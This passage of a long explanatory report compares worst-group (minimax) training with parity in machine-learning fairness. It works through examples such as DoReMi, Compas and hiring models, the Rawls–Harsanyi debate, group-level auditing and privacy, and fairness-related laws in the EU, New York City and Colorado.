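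In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025), the data mixture from OLMo, an open model, gave a lower loss than DoReMi's on four of five benchmarks at the largest training budget. *DataFlex* (2026) found that DoReMi beat the sources' natural proportions on a test of general knowledge, but one of DoReMi's scores was 25.6%, close to the 25% that guessing gives. It also reports that DoReMi's excess-loss objective gave more weight to sources with plenty of data, while a competing method gave more weight to small ones.

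Xie and colleagues suggest that DRO could help minority groups, but their experiments measure performance only by text source and task. A single source can mix many social groups. Web pages, for example, contain writing by and about all kinds of people, so a model can predict web text well on average while predicting a minority dialect badly.

### Real groups and deployed systems

Only the speech experiments tested worst-group training on data from real members of the groups. The preference experiments used simulated users or pairs built from national surveys, and DoReMi's groups were sources of text. In the speech experiments, the results for accents were mixed. Languages are also an imperfect stand-in for communities of speakers, because most of the recordings for a language in the main CTC-DRO tests came from a single collection, with its own speakers and recording conditions.

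The papers that introduced CTC-DRO, MaxMin-RLHF, Group Robust Preference Optimization and DoReMi describe research models and report no use in deployed systems. Bartelds and colleagues call for evaluation with the affected communities in varied real-world settings to check that every language community benefits.

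## Does helping the worst-off group close the gap between groups?

Worst-group training often narrows the gap in error between groups, but only as far as this helps the worst-off group. It aims for minimax fairness, which means making the worst-off group's error as low as possible. Parity, by contrast, means making a stated rate, such as the error rate or the selection rate, equal across groups. The two aims agree in the original example of the hundred people, but they can conflict in other cases, and then the developer has to choose between them.

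### No group gains from exactly equal errors

Diana and colleagues compare a minimax model with a model that gives every group the same error. Let m be the minimax model's highest group error and e the other model's common error. No available model has a highest group error below m, so m can't exceed e. For every group k, therefore,

error of group k under the minimax model ≤ m ≤ e

No group is worse off under the minimax model, and any group whose error is below e is better off.

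The result assumes that the developer chooses both models from the same class. Hardt and colleagues' method sets a separate cut-off for each group, so it might beat a minimax model that can't use group membership. The result also requires the developer to find the true minimum, using the same measure of error and the same population for both models, and it requires the groups' errors under parity to be exactly equal. If a parity rule allows them to differ by up to c, some group could be up to c better off under that rule. The result doesn't cover average-loss training, which often gives the majority a lower error than either minimax or parity does.

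A model is efficient if no other model lowers one group's loss without raising another's. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) describes the minimax solution, which worst-group training aims for, as the efficient model closest to equality. Average-loss training also gives an efficient model, so if there are two groups and the developer can mix models at random, worst-group training can't leave a wider gap in loss than average-loss training does.

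With three groups, helping the worst-off group can widen the gap. Suppose that average-loss training gives three equally large groups error rates of 30%, 10% and 10%, and worst-group training gives them 25%, 25% and 2%. The worst-off group's error rate falls by 5 points, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups grows from 20 points to 23.

### Equality through deliberate errors

Helping the worst-off group and closing the gap between groups can be very different aims when one group is harder to predict, as the running example shows. Suppose again that the minority's true values vary around 1 with a variance of 2, so its loss is (1 − θ)² + 2.

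| Aim of training | θ | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest average loss | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.81 | 0.29 |
| Lowest average loss with no group above 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.45 |
| Lowest worst-group loss | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.10 |
| Equal losses | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Worst-group training cuts the gap from 2.80 to 1. Closing the rest requires moving the prediction past both groups' means, to 1.5, which makes both groups worse off. Compared with the second row, the minority's loss is then the same and the majority's is nine times as high.

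To reach θ = 1.5 by weighting the groups, a developer would have to give the minority a weight of 1.5 and the majority a weight of −0.5, which rewards errors on the majority. Diana and colleagues explain that Agarwal and colleagues' method also needs negative weights when it equalises errors. Worst-group training never needs negative weights, which can turn a loss with a single valley into one that is hard to minimise.

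### Equal errors on real data

Diana and colleagues' first algorithm updates the group weights in the same way as group DRO, but it fits a complete new model in every round instead of taking one small step. The final model makes each prediction with one of the fitted models, chosen at random. With K groups and exact fits, the worst-group error is within ε of the lowest possible after ln K / (2ε²) rounds. For four groups, that is about 70 rounds for ε = 0.1 and 6,900 for ε = 0.01.

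One experiment compared worst-group training with Agarwal and colleagues' method, set to equalise errors across groups. It used data on hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the four seasons as groups. Equalising raised the error in winter and autumn to the level of the worst season and did not lower the error in any season.

The worst season's error was the same under both models, so the equal-error model was itself a minimax solution. The worst-group objective alone therefore doesn't rule out pointless harm to better-served groups. A developer also needs a rule for choosing among models that tie on worst-group error, such as picking the one with the lowest overall error.

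The researchers grouped people in the Compas data by race and by sex at the same time. The minimax model's group error rates ran from 29.5% to about 32.5%. Under the equal-error model they were all between 38% and 39%, so even the worst-off group's error rate rose by about 6 points. This probably overstates how much equalising error rates has to hurt that group. Neither algorithm can fit a yes-or-no classifier exactly, and a developer who could add random errors for the better-served groups might have equalised all the rates at about 32.5%. The figures also come from the training data, not from new cases.

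In a third dataset, the task was to predict violent crime in US communities, grouped by their largest racial group. Average-loss training gave the highest error for mainly black communities and the lowest, a squared error of 0.005, for mainly white ones. Worst-group training came close to parity, partly by raising the error for mainly white communities to slightly below that of three other groups, which ended almost level. The highest group error fell to just under 0.02.

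### A cap on the worst group's error

The second algorithm lets the developer choose how much overall accuracy to give up. It solves

minimise the overall error subject to Lₖ(θ) ≤ γ for every group k

Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the data. After every round, the algorithm raises the extra weight of any group whose error is above the cap γ and lowers it, but never below zero, for any group whose error is below the cap. If γ equals the minimax value, the solution is the minimax model with the lowest overall error. Raising the cap slightly can greatly reduce another group's loss. In the table above, allowing the minority's loss to rise from 2 to 2.25 cuts the majority's from 1 to 0.25. The proof for this algorithm is less practical than the first one because it requires up to 292,000 rounds with four groups and ε = 0.1.

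The cap is essential for false positive rates. A model that never predicts reoffending has a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it is a minimax solution, though a useless one. On Compas, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in the worst-off group. Capping that rate at 5% gave an overall error of 39%. Capping it at zero gave 44%, the same error as predicting reoffending for nobody.

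### Levelling down

Parity can also harm the better-served group without helping anyone, which philosophers call levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among black patients than among white ones. The developer can reclassify uncertain black patients from low to high risk. This finds more cancers but also causes more unnecessary scans, and at some point there are too many to justify going further. If a gap remains, the developer can still close it by reclassifying some white patients from high to low risk, but the system then misses more cancers in white patients and no black patient benefits.

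Developers produce this outcome unintentionally. A parity rule requires equal rates but doesn't set their level, so developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies it. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least where the model was unsure, so the way to reach parity that loses the least accuracy is to change uncertain cases in both groups, upwards in one and downwards in the other.

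Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern on income and credit data when they ran two popular fairness toolkits on standard examples. They acknowledge that it doesn't prove levelling down, because the advantaged group's loss may have been necessary for the other group's gain. They also cite clearer evidence from computer vision, where Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates while lowering the average rate in every group. Similarly, in Lahoti and colleagues' test on the Adult data, the method that reduced gaps in false positive rates left the worst-off group with a lower AUC than average-loss training did.

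Instead of parity, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group. For example, a system might have to find at least a set share of the cancers in each group. This is the same kind of constraint as Diana and colleagues' cap.

### Rawls's principle and Harsanyi's objection

The usual philosophical defence of minimax fairness is Rawls's difference principle. Rawls argues that people who didn't know their own position in society would choose its institutions by how the worst-off members fare under them.

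The economist John Harsanyi attacked this argument in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He first objected to maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. In his example, someone in New York has a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent offer in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of accepting is death in a crash, so maximin requires refusing, however unlikely a crash is. He then objected to the moral principle itself with an example in which two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient because that patient is worse off.

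Harsanyi would have people maximise their expected welfare, assuming an equal chance of being anyone. If a model's loss measures the harm to each person, this is the same as average-loss training. The antibiotic case closely resembles the table with the noisy minority, where worst-group training makes the majority much worse off to make the minority slightly better off.

Rawls (1974) replies in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that the principle of justice and the rule for choosing under uncertainty are very different, and he gives reasons for the principle that don't depend on the rule. This answers Harsanyi's flight example but not his antibiotic example. Rawls's reply to the antibiotic example is that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which doesn't apply to how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi responds that the same conflict arises when a country divides its medical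 budget among hundreds of thousands of people.

Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that neither side is technically mistaken about rational choice. Harsanyi's assumption that people have an equal chance of being anyone expresses an ideal of impersonality, whereas Rawls wanted to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. Rawls's ideal suggests an argument for worst-group training that doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's view that accidental influences from the past should not affect an agreement on basic principles. A group's share of a dataset is often such an accident, yet average-loss training gives the group influence in proportion to that share.

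But Rawls's reply to the antibiotic case also weakens the support that the difference principle gives to minimax fairness. A hospital's cancer model is much closer to a doctor's treatment decisions than to the basic institutions of a society. The people with the highest loss are also not necessarily the worst off in Rawls's sense, since a speech recogniser might serve a rich group worst. A developer who wants to use the minimax aim therefore needs to show that errors do serious harm in that application and that the worst-served group has a special claim to help.

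Harsanyi accepts maximin as a practical approximation, for instance in designing income taxes, because it requires less detailed comparisons of people's welfare. The minimax aim has a similar advantage, since the developer only has to identify the worst-off group. But this still requires losses that can be compared across groups, which the speech recognisers didn't have.

### When relative position matters

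The case for parity is strongest where a person's position relative to others matters in itself. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the view that large inequalities stop people from living as equal citizens by encouraging servility among the worst off and arrogance among the better off. If a police force's face recognition system makes twice as many false matches for one group as for another, people in the first group may reasonably object to the difference, even if no available system would make fewer errors on them.

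However, equal rates don't guarantee equal respect. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them. Black and white residents then had equal access because nobody could use a public pool, but the closure expressed contempt for the black residents who had asked to use them. Levelling down can also help a disadvantaged group. When a county in Oregon faced a lawsuit over same-sex marriage, it suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the matter, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support.

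The case for parity is also stronger when groups compete for something scarce. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that most colleges couldn't afford to fund every women's team at the level of the best-funded men's teams, so colleges have to reduce the men's advantage. Jobs and university places are also scarce, so an unfair advantage for one group directly reduces another group's chances. Accuracy in cancer screening isn't scarce in this way, since finding one patient's tumour doesn't require missing another's.

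### No errors and a large disparity

A hiring model can also have low error for every group and still produce unequal outcomes. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to an employer. The records used to train and test the model list 60 people in group A and 40 in group B as qualified, and the model's predictions match these records perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
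| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified according to the records | 60 | 40 |
| Selected | 60 | 40 |
| Errors | 0 | 0 |

Every group's error is zero, and equalised odds holds too. Yet the selection ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the four-fifths threshold used in US employment practice. (The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has concluded that the guidelines behind this threshold rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law.)

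*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives the general relation. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), then

gap in selection rates = gap in qualification rates × |TPR − FPR|

A model that guesses has equal true and false positive rates, so it selects both groups equally often. As the model improves, the difference between its true and false positive rates grows, and so does the gap between the groups' selection rates. Lowering every group's error can therefore widen this gap.

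To reach the threshold while hiring everyone qualified and keeping the error rates equal between groups, the employer must accept about 29% of the unqualified applicants in each group. The selection rates are then 71% and 57%, and 14% of all decisions are wrong. If the error rates may differ, the employer can instead accept eight unqualified applicants from group B. That gives a ratio of 48/60, or 0.8, and an error rate of 8% in group B. Both changes raise the worst-group error above zero, so a developer who minimises that error will make neither.

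The result changes if the developer applies the same principle to jobs instead of errors. Suppose the employer has only 50 places for the 100 qualified applicants. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) compares equal opportunity with max-min fairness. Max-min fairness here means dividing the number of qualified people hired from each group by the group's total number of applicants, then making the smaller of these shares as large as possible.

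| Rule | Hired from A | Hired from B | Share of A's qualified applicants | Share of B's qualified applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal opportunity | 30 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Max-min fairness | 25 | 25 | 42% | 63% |

Max-min fairness closes the gap in selection rates but opens one in true positive rates. If the groups had equal numbers of qualified applicants, equalizing one rate would also equalize the other. Whether helping the worst-off group closes a gap therefore depends partly on how the developer defines "well off".

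### When the recorded outcomes are unfair

If the records are correct, the gap of 20 points reflects a real difference in qualifications, perhaps due to unequal schooling. Now suppose instead that 60 people in each group are qualified, but managers wrongly recorded 20 of those in group B as unqualified. Suppose also that the managers were biased against graduates of certain schools, so a model can predict their decisions.

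| Model | Error in B according to the records | True error in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selects the 40 whom the records list as qualified | 0% | 20% |
| Selects all 60 who are really qualified | 20% | 0% |

Neither model makes any errors in group A. Worst-group training favors the first model, which repeats the managers' bias, over the fairer second model.

A different worst-case objective wouldn't help. Under the first model, every person's recorded loss is zero, so any weighted average of the losses is also zero. CVaR, chi-squared DRO and an adversary's weights would all indicate perfect service for every possible group. The features, groups and recorded outcomes are the same whether or not the managers were biased, so a developer can't use these data alone to tell whether they were. A fresh assessment of some rejected applicants could provide evidence of whether the managers were biased.

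The damage is less certain if the managers chose at random which records to falsify. Two thirds of the records for qualified people in group B would still be positive, so a yes-or-no model with the lowest error would select these people. But a model that estimates probabilities, and can tell the groups apart, would give them a 67% chance of being qualified and equally qualified people in group A a 100% chance. An employer with 50 places would then fill all of them from group A. Worst-group training would not correct the 67%, because it matches the records.

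Mittelstadt and colleagues mention a real case of the same problem. Some systems that decide which patients need extra care use past healthcare costs as a stand-in for illness. Patients from ethnic minorities often have less access to care, so their costs are lower than those of other patients who are equally ill. Worst-group training could make the cost predictions accurate for every group, but the system would still underestimate how ill minority patients are.

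Equalised odds has the same weakness because it compares people with the same recorded outcome. Demographic parity doesn't use outcomes, so the 20-point gap in selection rates is still visible. We can't tell from that gap whether the records are false, but it is a reason to check them.

### Which biases can worst-group training reduce?

Worst-group training can reduce a harm only if the harm raises the group's measured loss and some available model would lower it.

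| Cause of the harm | Does it raise the group's measured loss? | Could an available model lower that loss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The groups need different predictions, and the majority dominates training | Yes | Yes |
| The model relies on a shortcut that fails for a small group | Yes, if the model can't memorise the exceptions | Yes |
| The features predict the group's outcomes poorly | Yes | No |
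| The groups differ in recorded qualifications | Not necessarily | It wouldn't close the gap in selection rates |
| The recorded outcomes are unfair | Not reliably | Yes, by reproducing the unfairness |

Only the first two are suitable targets. Extra weight in training can't make up for poor features, and the last two require decisions about what the model should predict and how the employer should use its predictions, which changing the weights can't settle.

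## Why report disparities if training does not need them?

A developer can train a model for its worst-off group without computing a gap between groups, and CVaR training doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. The argument for reporting results by group anyway is that other people need them: the people the model is used to judge, the regulators and courts that protect those people, and the organisations deciding whether to use the model. They usually can't see how the developer trained it.

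### What an outsider can check without group data

A training objective is what the developer was trying to achieve, and the attempt may fail. When Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO on CelebA with standard settings, worst-group accuracy was no higher than with average-loss training. They knew this only because they measured it. A developer who hadn't could still have said truthfully that the model was trained for the worst-off group.

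A bound is better evidence, because an auditor can recompute it. CVaR needs only people's losses, so an auditor with no group data could still confirm that no large group is badly served. This works only if the test cases resemble the people the model will judge and the recorded outcomes are correct. The group must also be large enough. In the example of the hundred people, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.25 when θ = 0.5, so the ten worst-served people have a total loss of 2.5. As far as the bound can tell, two of them might account for all of it, with a loss of 1.25 each. In general, a group whose share g is smaller than α has only this guarantee:

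group loss ≤ (α/g) × CVaR at level α

For yes-or-no decisions, the bound is rarely low enough to be useful, even for large groups. An ordinary classifier's CVaR is its overall error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. The classifier can therefore guarantee an error rate of at most 20% in every group that makes up a tenth of the population only if it is wrong about no more than 2% of people overall. The best models on Compas are wrong about a third of people, so their bound for these groups is 100%. An auditor would need the groups' actual error rates.

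Changes in overall performance don't reliably reflect changes for the smallest group. Lahoti and colleagues removed race and sex before training and tuning, but kept them for the final evaluation. On the Adult data, chi-squared DRO raised the smallest group's AUC by almost 0.06 but overall AUC by only 0.001. On Compas, their own method lowered overall AUC by 0.005 even though the smallest group gained. They note that such methods are hard to evaluate in real applications without demographic data, and describe this as a limitation of the whole approach.

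### What people have done with group results

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) discusses tests that assess and report a system's performance separately for different groups. It gives three uses for the results: holding developers and owners to account, deciding whether to use a system, and finding ways to improve it. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly requires clinical trial results to be broken down by race, gender and age.

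Their best-known example is Gender Shades, a study of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Women with darker skin made up only 7.4% of one existing test collection and 4.4% of another, so the researchers built a new collection from official photographs of members of six national parliaments. All three systems had higher error rates for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall. Follow-up work found that the companies then addressed these disparities. One of them later stopped developing face-based systems, and another said it would not sell face recognition to US police. Those announcements came in 2020, during nationwide protests about policing, so the study was probably not their only cause.

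Group results can also serve as legal evidence. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes a 2021 investigation of the Dutch tax administration's system for detecting fraud in childcare benefits. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had no access to the model or to individual records. It had only counts of right and wrong past decisions for different groups, but these were enough to support a claim against the government for indirect discrimination.

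A person who has lost a benefit or a job offer cannot show from their own case that the system refuses their group more often. Each applicant sees only one decision, and a single refusal looks the same whether the system refuses all groups equally often or one group twice as often as the others.

Well-designed tests can also help assign responsibility. One team found that five commercial speech recognisers made many more errors for black speakers than for white ones. A recogniser has one part that interprets sounds and another that predicts likely words. The gap remained when both groups said the same words, so the word-predicting part was unlikely to explain it. A developer can use this result to decide which part to repair, and a court might use it to decide which supplier to question.

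Regulators may not enforce a rule against discrimination if nobody can measure the disparity. US rules prohibit lenders from discriminating by sexuality, but a manager in finance told Andrus and colleagues that regulators don't enforce this because they know the data is hard to get.

All of this supports publishing each group's results, not just the gap between them. In the earlier three-group example, worst-group training lowered the highest error rate but widened the gap. A reader who saw only the gap would think the model had become less fair. Readers can calculate selection rates, error rates and worst-group accuracy if they have four counts for each group (correct and incorrect approvals, correct and incorrect refusals). They can then judge the model by minimax fairness or by parity, whichever aim they think is right.

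### Privacy and misuse

Reporting results by group requires knowing who belongs to which group. Barocas and colleagues point out that a dataset containing this information can harm people, and that some people may not want an evaluation regardless of its benefits. Andrus and colleagues report that when a social media company asked its users whether they would share more demographic information, the consensus was no. The users wondered what the company would stop showing them if they did.

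The published results, at least, don't have to expose anyone. Zaccour and colleagues tested differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to published counts so that readers can't tell whether any particular person is in the data. Lower values of a setting called ε add more noise and give more privacy. At ε = 1, a count is typically off by one or two people, which changes a rate by about 0.1 percentage points in a group of 1,000 but by about 7 points in a group of 20.

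The researchers simulated audits of two models for racial disparities. One predicted which of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and the other predicted which of 221,702 New York residents had public health insurance. They trained each model on 70% of the data and audited it on the rest. When they used all the audit data and added noise to protect privacy (ε = 1), every estimate of the disparity fell within the 95% confidence interval of an audit without noise. With only 1,000 people, between 20% and 65% of the noisy estimates did, but samples of roughly that size gave similar results without noise, so the main problem was the small sample rather than the privacy protection.

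Noise in the published counts doesn't protect people from the organisation that holds the original records. The organisation can limit that risk by collecting group data only from volunteers who take part in a test, instead of from every customer. Some of the companies in Andrus and colleagues' interviews did this for race, with informed consent, payment and strict legal review. But people with good reason to fear the organisation, or to fear a government that could seize its records, may still refuse. If most of a group refuses, outsiders may not get a reliable figure for it.

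Companies also worry about their own legal risk. Interviewees described lawyers weighing the benefits of testing for bias against the chance that the results would leak or come out in a lawsuit. In industries without clear rules, many thought it safer not to collect the data. When reporting is voluntary, a company that looks for disparities takes on a risk that its competitors can avoid by not looking. Requiring every company to report would remove that advantage.

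### Categories that misdescribe people

Race and gender are social categories whose meaning varies between places and over time. Barocas and colleagues warn that official records may contradict how people see themselves, and that guessing someone's group from their appearance can be inaccurate and demeaning. Even self-reported data can be misleading. A product manager at a social media company told Andrus and colleagues that "custom gender" on its forms didn't mean non-binary, and that "unknown" covered both people who hadn't given their gender and people who had explicitly declined to.

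A developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing categories that fit the suspected harm. Gender Shades grouped people by skin tone instead of race, which makes sense for a system that processes photographs. If the concern is that users of a website treat each other differently by race, the relevant category is the race that other users perceive, which may differ from the race a person reports. But an observable trait can't always replace a social category. For example, sorting people only by hair length would provide little evidence about whether a system treats women worse than men.

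The objection that group categories are crude is a good reason to publish how the developer assigned people to groups and who was left out. It is a weaker reason to withhold the disparities, because people who discriminate use the same categories. Worst-group training with labels also relies on these categories, and the people categorized have no chance to object.

### Gaming the figures

A company that has to publish a number has a reason to improve it in the easiest way. An employer can raise a low selection rate by accepting unqualified applicants, as in the example of the four-fifths rule, or narrow a gap in error rates by making more mistakes on the better-served group.

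Publishing several figures makes them harder to game. Accepting unqualified applicants raises a group's selection rate but also its false positive rate, and if each group's error rate is public, readers can easily see when a company has closed a gap by making the model worse for the better-off group. A company could still tune its model to a known set of test cases. Lenders that hide their fairness tests from engineers do so partly to prevent this, according to an engineer who spoke to Andrus and colleagues. It might be better to keep only the test cases secret and give the engineers the results.

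### Reassuring figures

A company can also publish an honest figure that hides a serious harm. Suppose that a model is used on equal numbers of men and women of two races:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race A: error rate | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Race B: error rate | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Both races | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Reporting error rates by race alone or by sex alone shows no gap, although two of the four combinations of race and sex have three times the error rate of the other two. Barocas and colleagues therefore recommend reporting on combinations of attributes as well as on each attribute separately.

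The test conditions matter as much as the groups. Poor lighting makes all faces harder to detect, but the effect is greater for people with darker skin, so a test in good light can miss the disparity. A system can identify a face only after another system has detected it, so a test that uses only detected faces leaves out everyone the first system missed.

Figures can also suggest a problem that isn't there. A US government evaluation of face recognition found more missed matches for photographs of Asian people than for those of black or white people. The evaluators cautioned that the time between the two photographs in each pair also differed between groups, which might explain the result. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known evaluations exploratory, meaning they can reveal a possible disparity but not establish it.

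Error rates also can't reveal unfair records, as in the example of the biased managers, so companies should publish selection rates too. A company that reports a small gap should therefore always face further questions. But if it doesn't report the gap, all the same harms can stay hidden, and people have no figure to question.

### When companies control what auditors see

Most well-known evaluations have come from outsiders such as journalists and academics. Barocas and colleagues think that independence can make results more credible, but note that outsiders usually have fewer resources and can only observe how a system responds to different inputs. If a system's outputs aren't public, outsiders can't test it at all. Companies and governments can also refuse to cooperate. Zaccour and colleagues mention that the Dutch government refused a technical audit of a system for detecting welfare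 fraud, and that AlgorithmWatch abandoned a study of Instagram under pressure from Meta.

Partial cooperation can be worse than refusal if it produces a false result. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits using data degraded in ways that real auditors often encounter.

| What the auditor received | Effect on the measured disparity |
| --- | --- |
| 30% of the audit data | About two thirds of estimates fell within the confidence interval of the full audit |
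| 1,000 people, with a true gap of 7 points in selection rates | More than 10% of samples pointed to the wrong group as disadvantaged |
| 500 people, with the same gap | About 25% pointed to the wrong group |
| Data without one of the model's important inputs | Large disparities looked smaller or disappeared |
| Synthetic data, generated to resemble the real records | Disparities looked smaller, and one generator always suggested parity |

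The missing inputs caused trouble because the auditors had to run the model on incomplete records to get its predictions. An auditor who doesn't know which inputs the model uses may not notice that one is missing.

The results for large disparities may be too pessimistic. Neither model had a large racial disparity, so the researchers created one by assigning 95% of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group. Real disparities are usually related to people's other features, which might make them easier for synthetic data to reproduce. But synthetic data also failed to reproduce the original, smaller disparities. For the three generators with published figures, at most 8% of the estimates of these disparities fell within the interval from the real data.

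A company could therefore hand over poor data, claim to be transparent and appear to have a fairer model than it does. Zaccour and colleagues cite this risk of "audit-washing" as a reason to give auditors a right to good data. They recommend that organisations publish noisy counts by default and give independent auditors secure access to individual records, since counts can reveal a disparity but seldom its cause. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits at least once a year and give approved researchers access to data, but it doesn't cover an employer's hiring model or a bank's credit model.

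### What the law requires

As of December 2026, few of the main laws in this area require anyone to publish results by group, but worst-group training alone does not satisfy any of them.

| Law | Does it require measurement by group? | Does it require publication? | Does worst-group training satisfy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Providers must examine their data for bias | Not to the public | No, but it could count as a step against bias |
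| New York City's Local Law 144, hiring tools | Yes, every year | Yes, in summary | No |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | No | No | No, since its duties concern notice, records and review |
| US mortgage rules | Lenders must record applicants' race and sex | Yes, as loan records | No |
| US rules for most other consumer credit | No, and lenders mostly can't ask | No | There is no such duty to satisfy |
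| US disparate-impact law | Not directly | No | No, because it concerns outcomes |

### The European Union

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The requirement applies especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in the feedback loop that Hashimoto and colleagues studied. The Act doesn't prescribe a measure of disparity. Under the text adopted in 2024, a system's instructions must describe its performance for specific groups where appropriate, but these instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, not for the people it is used to assess.

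Group DRO or CVaR training could be one of the steps a provider takes to reduce bias. It wouldn't replace the examination for bias, because a provider who has only minimised a worst-case loss hasn't checked for discrimination against any particular group.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

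The Omnibus also added Article 4a, which allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as records of ethnic origin or health, in exceptional cases when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists the main conditions. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose, and the provider must restrict reuse, keep the data secure and delete it once the bias has been corrected. The article extends this permission to providers and users of other AI systems and models. EU data protection law otherwise remains in force, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

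Article 4a permits measurement but doesn't require it, and its limits reflect the privacy objection. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended that processing sensitive data remain strictly necessary, clearly defined in scope and subject to robust safeguards, as the National Law Review reports. Label-free training could make strict necessity harder to establish, because a critic might say that a provider who can reduce bias without sensitive data doesn't need it. That argument applies to correcting bias but not to detecting it, since the provider would still need the data to check whether the training worked. The simulations by Zaccour and colleagues also suggest that synthetic data will often be inadequate.

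If a provider deletes the sensitive data as required and keeps only the results, a later auditor can read the results but can't recompute them.

### New York City

Of these laws, Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, best matches the accountability argument. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. For tools that select candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The groups are based on sex, on race or ethnicity, and on combinations of the two. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

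The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a very low one. How the developer trained the tool is irrelevant. Worst-group training might not improve the published ratio, because it compares selection rates instead of errors. The hiring model that made no errors in either group had a ratio of 0.67.

Compliance appears to be poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 published audits and 13 notices telling candidates about the tools. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or strongly guide human decisions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, so an outsider can't tell an employer with no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

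The city's enforcement has depended largely on complaints, which candidates are unlikely to make about a tool they don't know exists. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of this enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Colorado

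Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, but it never took effect. It would have required organisations to take steps against algorithmic discrimination (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Businesses had criticised its requirements for risk management and impact assessments (Lathrop GPM, *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*). A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026, and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May.

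The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and education. An organisation must tell people before using such a tool and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can ask for instructions on correcting wrong data and for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Organisations must keep records for three years to show that they complied.

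None of this requires anyone to measure or publish results by group. Developers must tell the organisations that use their tools about "known limitations", including known risks, but a developer who has never tested a tool on different groups may know of no disparity to disclose. The rights to an explanation and a human review can help someone whose data was wrong, but they won't show that person whether the tool refuses people like them more often.

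Developers and users of a tool can still be liable under the state's discrimination laws, and complying with the act is no defence. Courts must decide how much of the fault belongs to each. This would be easier with group results that showed whether a disparity came from the tool or from how an employer used it, but the act doesn't ensure that such results exist.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's own duties, and organisations usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI might delay it, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave the January date on 20 November. The detailed rules were in draft in October. The state had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional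 violations" at first. In its response to the draft, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted a binding grace period instead.

### Lending and federal enforcement in the United States

US mortgage lenders must collect applicants' demographic data, whereas lenders are nearly barred from collecting it for most other consumer credit, according to Andrus and colleagues' interviewees. Lahoti and colleagues note that the exceptions generally cover data needed to test compliance with fair lending rules.

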